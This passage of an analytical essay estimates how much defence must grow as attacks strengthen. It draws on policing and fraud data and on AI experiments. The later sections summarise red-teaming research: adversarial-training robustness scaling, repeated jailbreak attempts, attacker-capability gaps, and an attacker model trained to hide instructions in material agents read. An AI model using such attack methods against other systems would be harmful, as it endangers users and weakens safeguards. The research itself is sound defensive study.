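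Private spending can also be too high. *The Adversarial Discount* argues, outside its formal model, that a firm's defences may only divert attackers to a less protected firm. Each firm then has a reason to outspend its neighbours even if this doesn't reduce the total number of break-ins. Sharing information about attacks would help them all, but each gets only a small part of the benefit. An industry could therefore spend too much on protecting individual firms and too little on working together to detect attacks.

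## Evidence from policing, fraud and cyber losses

Cities with a lot of crime tend to hire more police, so a simple comparison can make police look like a cause of crime. *Panic on the Streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2008) reports that, across the 42 police areas of England and Wales, those with 10 per cent more officers had about 8 per cent more crime in the year to March 2006. Data on companies' security budgets have the same problem. A study of how much defence is needed must therefore use changes in protection that the threat did not cause.

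### More police in London and in American cities

On 7 July 2005, four bombs exploded on London's transport network, and a second group's attempt failed two weeks later. For six weeks, police officers worked overtime to guard stations and public places in central London. Draca and colleagues compared the five boroughs that received most of the extra officers with the rest of London, and with the same weeks of the previous year. Relative to the rest of London, police hours in the five boroughs rose by about 34 per cent and crime fell by about 11 per cent. The ratio of the two gives an elasticity of crime with respect to police of about −0.32, so 10 per cent more policing reduces crime by about 3 per cent. The published version, Draca, Machin and Witt (2011), gives a range of −0.3 to −0.4.

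The fall in crime began and ended with the extra patrols, and no other six-week period that year showed a comparable fall. This suggests that the patrols reduced crime, rather than other effects of the bombs such as tourists and commuters staying at home. Thefts, robberies and assaults fell, but burglary and criminal damage, which officers outside a station can do little to prevent, did not. Draca and colleagues also found no strong evidence that criminals moved to other boroughs or waited until the patrols ended. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimated fall in crime halved when they allowed each borough to have its own trend.

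American researchers have had more data but no such convenient event. In 1997 the economist Steven Levitt used elections instead, because cities hire police faster in election years whether or not crime is rising. His estimates implied that 10 per cent more police would reduce murders by 30 per cent. A critique from 2002, which accompanies McCrary (2019), *Are Big Cities More Dangerous?*, found that a programming error had given the most weight to the crimes with the most erratic rates. With the error corrected, the election data showed no significant effect of police on any type of crime.

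Chalfin and McCrary (2015), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, found that the police figures themselves are unreliable. FBI records show that New York lost a quarter of its officers in 2003, leaving 28,614, and hired most of them back the next year. The department's own documents show that it had 36,700 officers in 2003. Such errors matter a great deal in studies of year-to-year changes, because the real changes are small. Chalfin and McCrary used the FBI figures and a separate Census Bureau survey to correct each other for 242 cities between 1960 and 2010. The elasticity for violent crime was −0.12 before the correction and −0.34 after it. For property crime it was −0.17 after the correction.

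This method does not fully solve the original problem, since a city may still hire officers because it expects more crime. Chalfin and McCrary controlled for city budgets, the local economy and anything that affected a whole state in a given year, and the estimates hardly changed. Any bias that remains would make police look less effective than they are. The journal version, Chalfin and McCrary (2018), describes the estimates as similar in size to those from studies of sudden changes in policing. The US Government Accountability Office's *Law Enforcement Officers* (2026), a review of peer-reviewed research, also concludes that more officers reduce crime.

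### From police numbers to ε

These studies measure how crime responds to police, while ε concerns how many more police a city needs when criminals become more active or more capable. Call this criminal pressure T, and measure it by the amount of crime that would occur with a fixed number of officers. If crime C is proportional to T and falls with the number of officers S to the power 0.34, then

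C = k × T / S^0.34

where k is a constant. Keeping C fixed requires S to grow as T^(1/0.34), so ε is about 2.9. A city in which criminal pressure doubled would need 7.7 times as many officers to keep violent crime at the same level. Chalfin and McCrary's estimates for other crimes give very different answers.

| Type of crime | Elasticity with respect to police | ε | Police needed if pressure doubles |
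|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | −0.67 | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| Robbery | −0.56 | 1.8 | 3.4 times |
| All crime, weighted by its cost to victims | −0.47 | 2.1 | 4.4 times |
| All violent crime | −0.34 | 2.9 | 7.7 times |
| Burglary | −0.23 | 4.3 | 20 times |
| All property crime | −0.17 | 5.9 | 59 times |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the murder figure runs from −0.19 to −1.15, which puts ε somewhere from 5.3 to 0.9. That range is too wide to show whether growth is sublinear or superlinear.

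No city would hire 7.7 times as many officers if violent crime doubled. A city that minimised the combined cost of police and crime would hire about 1.7 times as many and accept 1.7 times as much crime. Its hiring would therefore suggest an ε below 1, even though the true value was close to 3.

### Why the estimate may not extrapolate

The formula assumes that each 1 per cent increase in police has the same percentage effect on crime, however many officers a city already has. The data can't confirm this, because police numbers rarely change by much. An elasticity of −0.34 at today's staffing levels is also consistent with each added officer preventing the same percentage of the remaining crime, or with police being unable to do anything about half of all crime.

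| Assumption | Fall in crime with 34% more police | Police needed if pressure doubles | Police needed if pressure rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity | 9.5% | 7.7 times | 870 times |
| Each added officer prevents the same percentage of remaining crime | 10.9% | 3.0 times | 7.8 times |
| Police cannot affect half of all crime | 9.0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

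For an increase as large as London's, the three assumptions give results that differ by less than two percentage points, which is smaller than the London estimate's standard error of 2.7 points. But the results differ enormously for a tenfold rise in pressure. Under the second assumption, ε starts at 2.9 but falls below 1 once the police force has roughly tripled.

The calculation also assumes that crime doubles when pressure doubles. More generally, ε is the elasticity of crime with respect to pressure divided by the size of its elasticity with respect to police, and these studies estimate only the second. Crime might respond more than proportionally to pressure if more cases leave officers less time for each one. If deterrence depends on officers per crime rather than the total number of officers, ε is exactly 1 higher. For violent crime it would be 3.9, and doubling the pressure would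 require 15 times as many police.

Other considerations suggest the estimate is too high. A city can also install better street lights, and its residents can buy better locks. If another protection reduced crime as effectively as police, and the city expanded both at the same rate, ε would fall from 2.9 to 1.5. Chalfin and McCrary point out that their figures describe police departments working as usual, so extra officers could probably prevent more crime if departments used them better, for example by concentrating them where crime is most common.

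These studies measure the short-run elasticity, which McCrary distinguishes from the long-run elasticity, which takes much stronger assumptions to estimate. The two could differ because criminals may get used to extra patrols after a few months, or because the patrols may lead to arrests that keep reducing crime for years.

The cost-weighted elasticity gives strange results over long periods. In the US cities Chalfin and McCrary studied, the cost of violent crime per resident quadrupled between 1960 and 1990, while the number of officers per resident rose by about 60 per cent. The elasticity implies that keeping the cost at its 1960 level would have required about 30 times as many officers per resident as in 1960. The cost then halved by 2010. Police numbers grew strongly in the 1990s and hardly at all after 2000, but by the same measure, halving the cost through policing alone would have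 required more than four times as many officers. Changes in criminal pressure, or in protections other than police, must have mattered much more than the number of officers.

The figures since 1980 support this. The number of officers has roughly doubled, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Updated Collection of Law Enforcement Data Reveals Key Trends in American Policing*. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* gives 30.3 officers per 1,000 serious crimes in 1980 and 107.0 in 2024. Together, these figures imply that serious crime fell by more than 40 per cent. Most serious crime is property crime, and if the elasticity is −0.17, doubling the police should have reduced property crime by only 11 per cent. The crime count is also incomplete, because it covers only crimes reported to the police in a fixed list of categories, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Data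 Sources and Methodological Notes for Policing* (2026). The list includes burglary and car theft but not fraud, so the count would fall if a burglar switched to online scams.

### Crime and police in large cities

Larger cities often have more crime per resident, and researchers have fitted power laws to this relationship. Yang, Papachristos and Abrams (2019), in *Modeling the origin of urban output scaling laws*, cite earlier work that found an exponent of about 1.16 for serious crime. With that exponent, a city ten times as large has about 14 times as much serious crime. Yang and colleagues found large differences between types of crime: robbery grew faster than population, while rape grew roughly in proportion to it.

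The exponent also depends on how researchers count people. In England and Wales, theft and burglary rise faster than a city's population and commuters combined, but roughly in proportion to population when the number of commuters is held constant. Earlier estimates from the growth of American cities over time were so low that they implied the country could reduce crime by moving everyone into one city. McCrary corrected for errors in the population figures and found that crime rises nearly in proportion to population.

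Police numbers don't follow a single power law as population grows. Goodison (2022), in *Local Police Departments Personnel, 2020*, reports that American departments serving fewer than 2,500 people had 3.8 officers per 1,000 residents, compared with 1.6 for those serving 50,000 to 249,999 and 3.0 for those serving a million or more. At these rates, a town of 2,000 has about eight officers, a city of 150,000 has 240 and a city of 2 million has 6,000. The exponent relating officers to population is about 0.8 between the town and the smaller city, and about 1.2 between the two cities. The town's high ratio probably reflects a minimum staffing level that has little to do with crime, since somebody has to be on duty at night.

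The exponent for police in large cities divided by the exponent for crime is about 1.1, but this ratio is not ε, because ε requires a constant level of risk and residents of larger cities often face more crime. City size is also not a measure of attack capability. A large city has more criminals, but it also has more victims, more goods to steal and more tax revenue to pay for police.

Politics also affects police staffing. In *Local Politics and Police Strength*, Stucky (2005) studied 945 American cities and found more police employees per resident in those with elected mayors, district-based councils and partisan elections, after allowing for other differences. If two cities with the same amount of crime employ different numbers of police because they elect their councils differently, at least one of those numbers is a poor measure of how much defence is needed.

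An exponent for police numbers can reflect nothing more than how officers were assigned, as a simulation of the Brazilian city of Fortaleza shows. Caminha and Furtado (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Human Mobility on Police Allocation*, started from evidence that property crime grew as the 1.15 power of the number of people passing through an area. They then assigned 10,000 simulated officers to areas in proportion to recorded crime. The number of officers grew as the 1.18 power of the number of people, close to the exponent for crime. This result follows from the assignment rule and would have been the same if the officers had no effect on crime.

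### Card and bank fraud

Banks keep better records of attacks than cities do, because they know about many of the frauds they stop. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, publishes how much money criminals steal and how much banks stop them from stealing. Its main series covers unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes a payment without the customer's consent.

| Year | Unauthorised fraud: stolen | Unauthorised fraud: prevented | Share prevented | Stolen by tricking customers into paying |
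|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £732m | £1.46bn | 67% | £236m |
| 2024 | £722m | £1.45bn | 67% | £451m |

Adding the stolen and prevented amounts gives a rough measure of attempted fraud, which police statistics lack. The total was about £2.2 billion in both years. Because the value of the attacks that banks could see hardly changed, the steady 67 per cent provides almost no evidence about ε.

The amount criminals stole by persuading customers to send the money themselves, however, nearly doubled. Banks find this kind of fraud harder to stop because the real customer logs in and approves the payment. Better protection against one attack may have encouraged criminals to switch to another. If so, data covering only the first attack would make the defence look more successful than it was. The prevented amounts leave out fraud that criminals never tried because they expected to fail.

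Payment card fraud is usually measured as the amount lost for every $100 spent. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, put worldwide losses at about 4.5 cents per $100 in 2010, 7 cents in 2016 and 6.5 cents in 2023. Total losses rose from $7.6 billion to almost $34 billion between 2010 and 2023, but most of that increase came from people spending more with their cards.

From 2016 to 2023, card companies kept the rate of fraud fairly steady while criminals' tools improved. They stayed close to a constant-risk curve, but calculating ε would require knowing how much attack effort and defence spending grew, and the Nilson figures include neither. If criminals' efforts doubled, ε was about 0.26 if the companies spent 20 per cent more on security, and about 1.6 if they tripled their spending.

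### The cost of cybercrime

Ross Anderson, who devised the example of Paddy and Brian, worked with economists and computer scientists on *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), which separates criminals' income from the other costs of cybercrime. The paper describes a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. The network earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam.

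These figures show how much is spent, but give little evidence of how spending grows with attacks. A spam filter costs about the same to develop whether it blocks a million messages or a billion, so the enormous cost is compatible with a very low ε.

In *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), the same researchers found that payment fraud had doubled in value in seven years but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. They also concluded that about half of all property crime by then took place online. The fall in burglary and car theft is therefore a poor guide to whether criminals as a whole had become weaker.

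Broader figures for losses and budgets are easy to find but much harder to interpret. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $16.6 billion in 2024, a factor of 4.7. Over the same period, the research firm Gartner estimates that world spending on information security rose from about $120 billion to $193 billion, a factor of 1.6. Treating reported losses as a measure of attacks would suggest an ε of about 0.3.

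That conclusion would be mistaken even if both figures were accurate. If losses nearly quintupled, defenders did not keep risk constant, so their spending does not show how much defence that would have required. The two series also cover different things. Investment scams accounted for about $6.6 billion of the losses reported in 2024, and a company's firewall does not stop someone from sending savings to a fake investment website. Reported losses also rise when more victims file complaints. Security spending rises when companies buy more computers or a new law requires an audit, even if attackers have not become more capable.

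### Has the balance ever changed much?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, uses long-run trends to argue that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance should have to provide strong evidence. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overrun the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen a millionfold without any visible increase in biological attacks. Deaths in war as a share of the world's population show no clear trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to aircraft.

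One suggested explanation is that attackers usually have to defend themselves too. Hackers need to protect their own computers, and an invading army has to hold the land it takes, so a technology that makes attack easier helps a country's enemies as well as the country itself.

Tabarrok also mentions that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, a 4.8-fold increase. Suppose that risk and attackers' budgets stayed the same, while cheaper computing increased attackers' capability ten-million-fold. ε then seems to be only 0.1 if defence is measured in dollars. But each dollar of defence also bought ten million times as much computing, so defence measured in computing grew 48-million-fold, and ε is 1.1.

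The second figure is the right one for comparing the two sides' efforts because it measures both in the same units. Tabarrok suggests that the budget grew roughly in line with the economy and the share of it that is online. If so, the military spent more because there was more to protect, and ε was about 1. Proportional growth would produce a stable balance when technology helps both sides equally, so the balance is not evidence that defenders can respond to much stronger attackers with only a little more effort.

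Several readers objected to the evidence. Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, named technologies that did change the balance, such as castles, the cannons that later made them obsolete, and the machine guns and barbed wire of the First World War. Stewart thinks the number of deaths in war is a poor measure of the balance because so many other things affect it. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a longer reply, adds that an advantage for defence can raise the death rate by making wars last longer, as in the First World War.

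Losses can also stay stable while the cost of protection rises. Rifles now let an assassin shoot from half a kilometre away, but American presidents have not become much easier to kill, partly because the Secret Service moves them in armoured cars and puts them behind bulletproof glass. We can learn little from the number of assassinations about how much that protection costs, or about what presidents have given up, such as riding through a city in an open car. A shop that stops accepting cheques will have no more cheque fraud, and a hospital that disconnects its records from the internet will suffer fewer data thefts. Their losses fall because they have stopped doing something useful, and the inconvenience to customers and doctors doesn't appear in any security budget.

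The rarest disasters may be missing from the record. The writer gwern points out in a comment that nuclear weapons could kill far more people than any war has, and that fewer than ten countries have been able to build the worst designs. If the chance of a nuclear war were 3.7 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would still be 5 per cent. So the absence of such a war since 1945 doesn't rule out a risk most people would consider intolerable. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* also observes that the worst conflicts have become deadlier. Wars that killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide were unknown before 1600 and have happened several times a century since. One reader replied that this may only show that more of the world now fights at the same time. The English Civil War, for example, killed about 4.5 per cent of the population but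 hardly affected the global figure.

Past stability may not carry over to attackers with nothing to defend. Wei Dai, another commenter, gives the example of someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes a related argument about an AI that does not need breathable air, and adds that a brief advantage may be enough for an attacker to win permanently. A long-run average would not show that advantage.

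Speed might also matter in a way the historical record does not capture. The commenter finm suggests that if people take a fixed time to respond, the delay may be harmless until attacks become very fast. Another commenter, Marcel D, built a simple simulation that reproduced the early stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, in which growth on both sides helps attackers. Marcel D warns that the simulation may contain errors.

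Tabarrok's argument is still a good reason to doubt predictions that a single invention will leave defenders helpless. People have usually adapted, and losses have usually stayed limited. But for cybersecurity, there is little evidence either way. The commenter christian.r notes that the public knows little about how many offensive cyber operations governments carry out, so the balance between attack and defence may look stable partly because operations are kept secret.

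### Ranking the evidence

Estimating ε requires measurements of attack, defence and outcome, and a reason to think that changes in one caused changes in another. The table ranks the datasets from most to least informative about ε.

| Evidence | Attack | Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| London after the 2005 bombs | Not measured, but other boroughs provide a comparison | Police hours, which rose for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime | Recorded crime |
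| 242 American cities | Not measured | Police numbers, corrected for errors | Recorded crime |
| British bank fraud | Value of attempts that banks detected | Not measured | Money stolen |
| Worldwide card fraud | Not measured | Not measured | Losses per $100 spent |
| Crime and police by city size | Not measured | Police numbers, which depend on crime and politics | Recorded crime |
| Cybercrime losses and security budgets | Not measured | Total spending, much of it on unrelated threats | Reported losses |
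| Deaths in war since 1400 | Not measured | Not measured | Deaths on both sides |

The extra policing in London had a clear cause, but the estimate covers only six weeks and one moderate increase. The American data cover far more places and years but leave more doubt about why police numbers changed. Both suggest that after a small rise in criminal pressure, holding crime constant with police alone would take a much larger percentage increase in policing, but neither supports a forecast for a tenfold rise in pressure.

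British banks measure attacks better than any police force does, but their published figures leave out what they spend on stopping attacks. A bank could estimate ε more directly than any of these studies by combining its records of attempted fraud with its security costs, provided it changed its defences for reasons other than a recent rise in fraud.

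## Experiments with AI attackers and defenders

AI researchers can vary the attacker's and the defender's computing power separately and repeat the contest thousands of times, which a bank cannot do with real criminals. Most of their experiments measure how an attacker's success grows with computing power, attempts or skill. Far fewer measure how much a defender must add to bring that success back down, although ε depends on both.

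### Attack compute and adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured both attacks and defences. Their defence was adversarial training, which meant repeatedly attacking a model, adding the attacked examples to its training data and retraining it. Their main family of models, Pythia, ranged from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Most of the tasks were simple judgements, such as whether an email was spam or whether a film review was positive. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify a text it had previously classified correctly.

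Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one model was easier to attack than another despite having more than 50 times as many parameters. Differences between sizes were smaller in a second model family, Qwen2.5.

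Adversarial training helped much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent for models of every size. But attackers who used more computing power did steadily better, whether or not the model had been trained this way.

For the spam task, Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2 per cent of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted attack compute against defence compute on logarithmic axes. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker succeeded more often when both sides doubled their compute. The slope equals 1/ε because defence compute is on the horizontal axis, so ε was above 1.

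How much more adversarial training defenders need depends heavily on the slope. A hundredfold rise in attack compute would require about 170 times as much adversarial training with a slope of 0.9, and 10,000 times as much with a slope of 0.5. The absolute amount of compute favours defenders more than its growth rate does, because one training run protects a model against every attacker, while the attackers in this experiment had to spend compute on each text separately.

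### The effect of model size

In the same plot, however, the curves for larger models lay further towards the defender's side, so attackers needed more compute to overcome a given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

Part of this shift occurs only because larger models take more compute to run. Suppose a model ten times as large needed the same number of training rounds, and attackers needed the same number of steps to break it. Each round and each step would use about ten times as much compute. If the slope were 0.5, the larger model's curve would then be about three times higher at any given amount of defence compute, even though neither side had improved. The rest of the shift is a real gain, because larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the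 same robustness, and larger Pythia models also took more steps to attack.

A defender who can choose the model's size might therefore have a lower ε than one who can only train it for longer. Suppose that the slope is 0.5 and that attacks on a model ten times larger need ten times as much compute, given the same amount of adversarial training. If attack compute rises a hundredfold, the defender has these choices.

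| Model size | Adversarial training needed | Cost of each ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10,000 times as much | Unchanged |
| 10 times as large | 100 times as much | About 10 times as much |
| 100 times as large | Unchanged | About 100 times as much |

The plot counts only the computing used for adversarial training, so it leaves out the computing needed to build a larger model and run it for every customer. A company that wants a larger model anyway, for its better performance, gets the extra protection at little extra cost. But a more capable model is also a more attractive target, as Howe and colleagues point out.

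The experiments used known training methods and attacks, which also favours defenders. Training against a strong attack protected models against a weaker one. No model became reliably safer against the attack variant least like those in training, and ε was higher whenever the attack was new to the defender.

These models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and classifying spam is much simpler than the work AI agents now do. The attack methods are also a few years old, and Howe and colleagues mention more efficient ways of finding training examples that might change the slopes in the defender's favour. The experiment is good evidence that ε can exceed 1 for one important defence, but applying its slopes to a current model would be reckless.

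### More attempts at the same request

Attackers can also use computing power to make repeated attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied records of repeated attempts to make AI models from several leading companies answer 159 harmful requests. If each attempt at a given request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k.

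The average over all the requests behaved differently. It followed

−ln(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the kind of attack. Once the success rate is high, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests that the attacker has not yet got an answer to. If b is 0.5, for example, and 10 per cent of requests still resist after 100 attempts each, about 1 per cent will resist after 10,000. Exponential decline on every request would have removed the remainder much faster.

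This power law arises because some requests are far harder to get through than others. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that it appears when very small values of p are common enough that their density near zero follows p^(b−1). The exception in the data, a small Llama model, supports this explanation. Attackers eventually got through on every request to that model, and its curve fell faster than any power law. The same kind of variation can make calculations about layered defences wrong, because the attacks that are hardest to stop determine how many layers are needed.

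For a well-defended model, the formula for a single request is more useful than the average. To hold the risk constant, the defender must again cut p in proportion to the number of attempts. If each tenfold cut in p required ten times the resources, ε would be 1. If each tenfold cut required the same fixed amount, defence needs would grow logarithmically. These records do not show which case holds, because they cover attacks on finished models.

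### The capability gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied the capability of both attacker and target, rather than the number of attempts. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs of AI models on 50 kinds of harmful request, with up to 25 attempts at each. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

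An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its capability score. Against a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve as the gap between the two scores changed. It was high when the attacker was at least as capable as the target and fell quickly once the target was more capable. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family also came close to predicting results for newer models from Google and OpenAI.

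Panfilov and colleagues get the S-shaped curve by converting both the attack success rate and the test scores to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and fitting a straight line. This is the difference form from contest models, with the log-odds of a correct answer in place of effort. It is also the ratio form if we measure capability by the odds of a correct answer. An attacker whose score rises from 50 to 80 per cent quadruples those odds, and the target must then quadruple its own odds to stay as safe. This gives an ε of 1, but only because equal improvements on the two sides always cancel out in a formula based on the gap.

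A test score is also an odd measure of defence, because companies do not usually protect a model by making it better at science questions, and they can protect it in other ways. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues take as a sign that heavy safety training can keep a model safe for longer against stronger attackers.

Given this curve, people who test models by hand should find them harder to break as the models improve. A company that keeps an old model in service should expect more successful attacks as better models become freely available. Weaker overseers also succeed less often as the capability gap between them and the systems they supervise grows.

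### GPT-Red and training on a large scale

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a much larger version of adversarial training. The researchers trained a model to attack other AI agents, mainly by hiding instructions in material the agents read. They rewarded it for successful attacks while rewarding a varied group of defending models for resisting the attacks and finishing their work. The run used about as much computing power as the final training stage of OpenAI's recent products, and the paper describes it as the largest documented training run for AI safety.

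In one test, an earlier attacker succeeded more often when it could send more queries to its target. With the same number of queries, an attacker that learned from each reply succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, and the difference grew with the number of queries. Formulas that treat attempts as independent may therefore underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

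Training also changed how much an attacker could do with a larger budget. On ten tasks that involved stealing simulated data, GPT-Red and the ordinary GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easier ones. On the harder ones, GPT-5.5 stalled, while GPT-Red kept making progress as it used more tokens. Skill and resources therefore multiply each other's effects, and the ε a defender faces could be much higher when a skilled attacker's budget grows than when an unskilled attacker's does.

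OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked successive OpenAI models in scenarios held back from training, its success rate fell with each generation, to below 4 per cent for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of one particularly difficult class of attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. The hardest tests used whole categories of attack and task that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of training. Resistance in these tests ranged from just over 50 per cent to 89 per cent, so the training carried over only partly to new situations.

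An average attack success rate of 4 per cent can describe very different levels of safety. If every scenario had a 4 per cent chance of failing at each independent attempt, 100 attempts would break about 98 per cent of the scenarios. If 4 per cent of scenarios always failed and the rest never did, 100 attempts would break only those 4 per cent. A defender who expects many more attempts needs to know which case is closer to the truth.

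Both sides used a great deal of computing, but these figures do not give ε, because successive GPT models differ in many ways besides the amount of adversarial training. The paper has no series of models that differ only in that amount. GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks by GPT-Red, the model that later tested it, and an outside attacker might use methods that GPT-Red never found. But the tests left out the extra safeguards around OpenAI's products, so real attacks should succeed less often.

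Wallace and colleagues hope that better defenders will train better attackers, which will then train still better defenders. This will keep users safe only if the defender gains more from each cycle than outside attackers gain in the same time. An outside attacker would now have to pay for a system comparable to GPT-Red, but that may soon change, since the ordinary GPT-5.5 already did about as well as human experts when each could make only one attack in a scenario.

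### Filters that check every request

Companies can also use a separate model, called a safety classifier, to check the requests sent to the main model or the answers it gives. As with other kinds of inspection, more attacks add little to the cost as long as honest requests greatly outnumber them.

More skilled attackers could be much more expensive to defend against. Suppose a company's classifier adds 5 per cent to the cost of each request. If recognising skilled attacks takes a classifier ten times as large, the added cost rises to 50 per cent on every request, including honest ones. The elasticity of the classifier's cost is therefore close to zero with respect to the number of attempts, but may be high with respect to the attackers' skill. A company can reduce the expense by running a cheap check on every request and a costly one only on suspicious requests, but this works only if the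 cheap check detects the skilled attackers.

### Offence and defence on a budget

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares network attack and defence in dollars. It tested AI agents on two sets of public problems. In the offensive set, Cybench, agents had to break into 39 small test systems. In the defensive set, they had to search a fictional company's computer records to answer 31 questions about two past attacks on it. Correct answers earned points, with deductions for hints.

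Most agents could spend up to $2.10 on a problem. Kassianik and colleagues then replayed the finished runs, counting a problem as failed if the agent had spent more than $0.80 on it. The difference in results shows how much the extra money contributed. The table also shows what share of the failures under the lower limit became successes under the higher one.

| Model | Offence: $0.80 limit to full budget | Failures removed | Defence: $0.80 limit to full budget | Failures removed |
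|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 42% | 91.3% to 93.9% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | about 30% | 74.1% to 81.0% | 27% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 43% | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0% |

Removing the $0.80 spending limit added 18.8 percentage points to Claude Opus 4.8's offensive score. In a separate test, raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's defensive limit from $2.10 to $4.20 added only 0.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.9 to +6.9. At first sight, extra money seems to help attackers far more than defenders.

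GPT-5.5 had the opposite result, gaining 2.6 points on offence and 6.9 on defence. Much of the disagreement arises because each model already scored near the maximum on one kind of problem. Claude Opus 4.8 could gain at most 8.7 points on defence, and GPT-5.5 could gain at most 8.5 on offence. The extra money removed a similar share of these two models' failures on both kinds of problem.

The doubled budget is also weaker evidence than it looks because the agent did not spend more in total. DeepSeek v4 Flash's defensive runs cost $43.50 under the lower limit and $39.29 under the higher one. Eight of 93 runs under the lower budget and 14 of 93 under the higher one stopped because they reached a limit on the number of messages. The test therefore shows that this agent made little use of a larger budget, not that a defender could gain nothing by spending more.

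Another problem is that the defensive questions are old and public, so models may have learned the answers in training. When Kassianik and colleagues gave the models the questions without tools or access to the records, GPT-5.5 scored 54.9 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.0 per cent. Claude Fable 5 scored only 14.6 per cent, although with the records it had scored 88.4 per cent, more than GPT-5.5's 81.0 per cent. A bigger budget cannot improve an answer that a model already remembers, so this contamination makes extra spending on defence look less useful than it is. The effect also differs between models.

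Even with better questions, these scores could not be used to estimate ε. The defenders investigated old attacks while the attackers targeted unrelated, undefended systems, so we don't know how much less likely a new break-in becomes when a defender answers one more question correctly. To estimate ε, we would need to know how much more a defender must spend to bring Claude Opus 4.8's success rate back to 55.6 per cent after its attack budget rises, and no defender in the experiment could affect that rate.

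Money may nevertheless help attackers more in some kinds of work. Kassianik and colleagues observed that extra spending on offence gave agents time to explore and recover from false starts. On defence, it often paid for more searches after the agent had overlooked the crucial evidence. AISI has found, more generally, that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An attacker can usually tell whether it has got in, but an investigator who finds a plausible explanation may never learn that it was wrong. Defenders might therefore get more from the same budget if they could test their conclusions more easily.

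Access rules affected the results more than money did in several of the offensive tests. Claude Fable 5 refused all the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of them and scored 9.4 per cent. It scored 87.2 per cent in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, although other conditions may also have changed. Refusals cost a defender very little, but attackers can avoid them by choosing a different model. DeepSeek v4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, refused none of the problems and solved 86 per cent of them.

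### What a larger token budget does for attackers

AISI has measured the attacking side in more detail and found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate on its narrow cyber tasks by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million therefore helps about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million, but uses ten times as many extra tokens. Agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and AISI reports that the latest models improved further with budgets above 100 million.

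Attackers face diminishing returns, but defenders may face them too, so defenders can't necessarily relax. Suppose each doubling of attack compute adds x percentage points to the success rate, and each doubling of defence compute removes y points. To cancel one doubling of attack, the defender needs x/y doublings of defence, so ε is x/y. If x is 4 and y is 2, ε is 2 even though both sides face steeply diminishing returns. AISI's curves measure x, but these tasks have no defender, so they can't be used to measure y.

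AISI has also measured how the computing an agent needs grows with the length of a task, defined as the time a skilled person would take. This matters for defences that work by making an attack longer. Suppose the tokens needed grow as the length of the task to the power β. If an attacker then has k times as many tokens, the defender must make the attack k^(1/β) times as long. ε is therefore 1/β if the cost of lengthening an attack is proportional to the length.

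The uncertainty in β is large enough to change the conclusion. AISI gives a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which would put ε between 1 and about 1.4. In its rounded examples, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. These examples suggest that β is nearer 1.8 and ε is between 0.5 and 0.6. AISI cautions that individual tasks vary widely around the trend and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. It says the full analysis is forthcoming.

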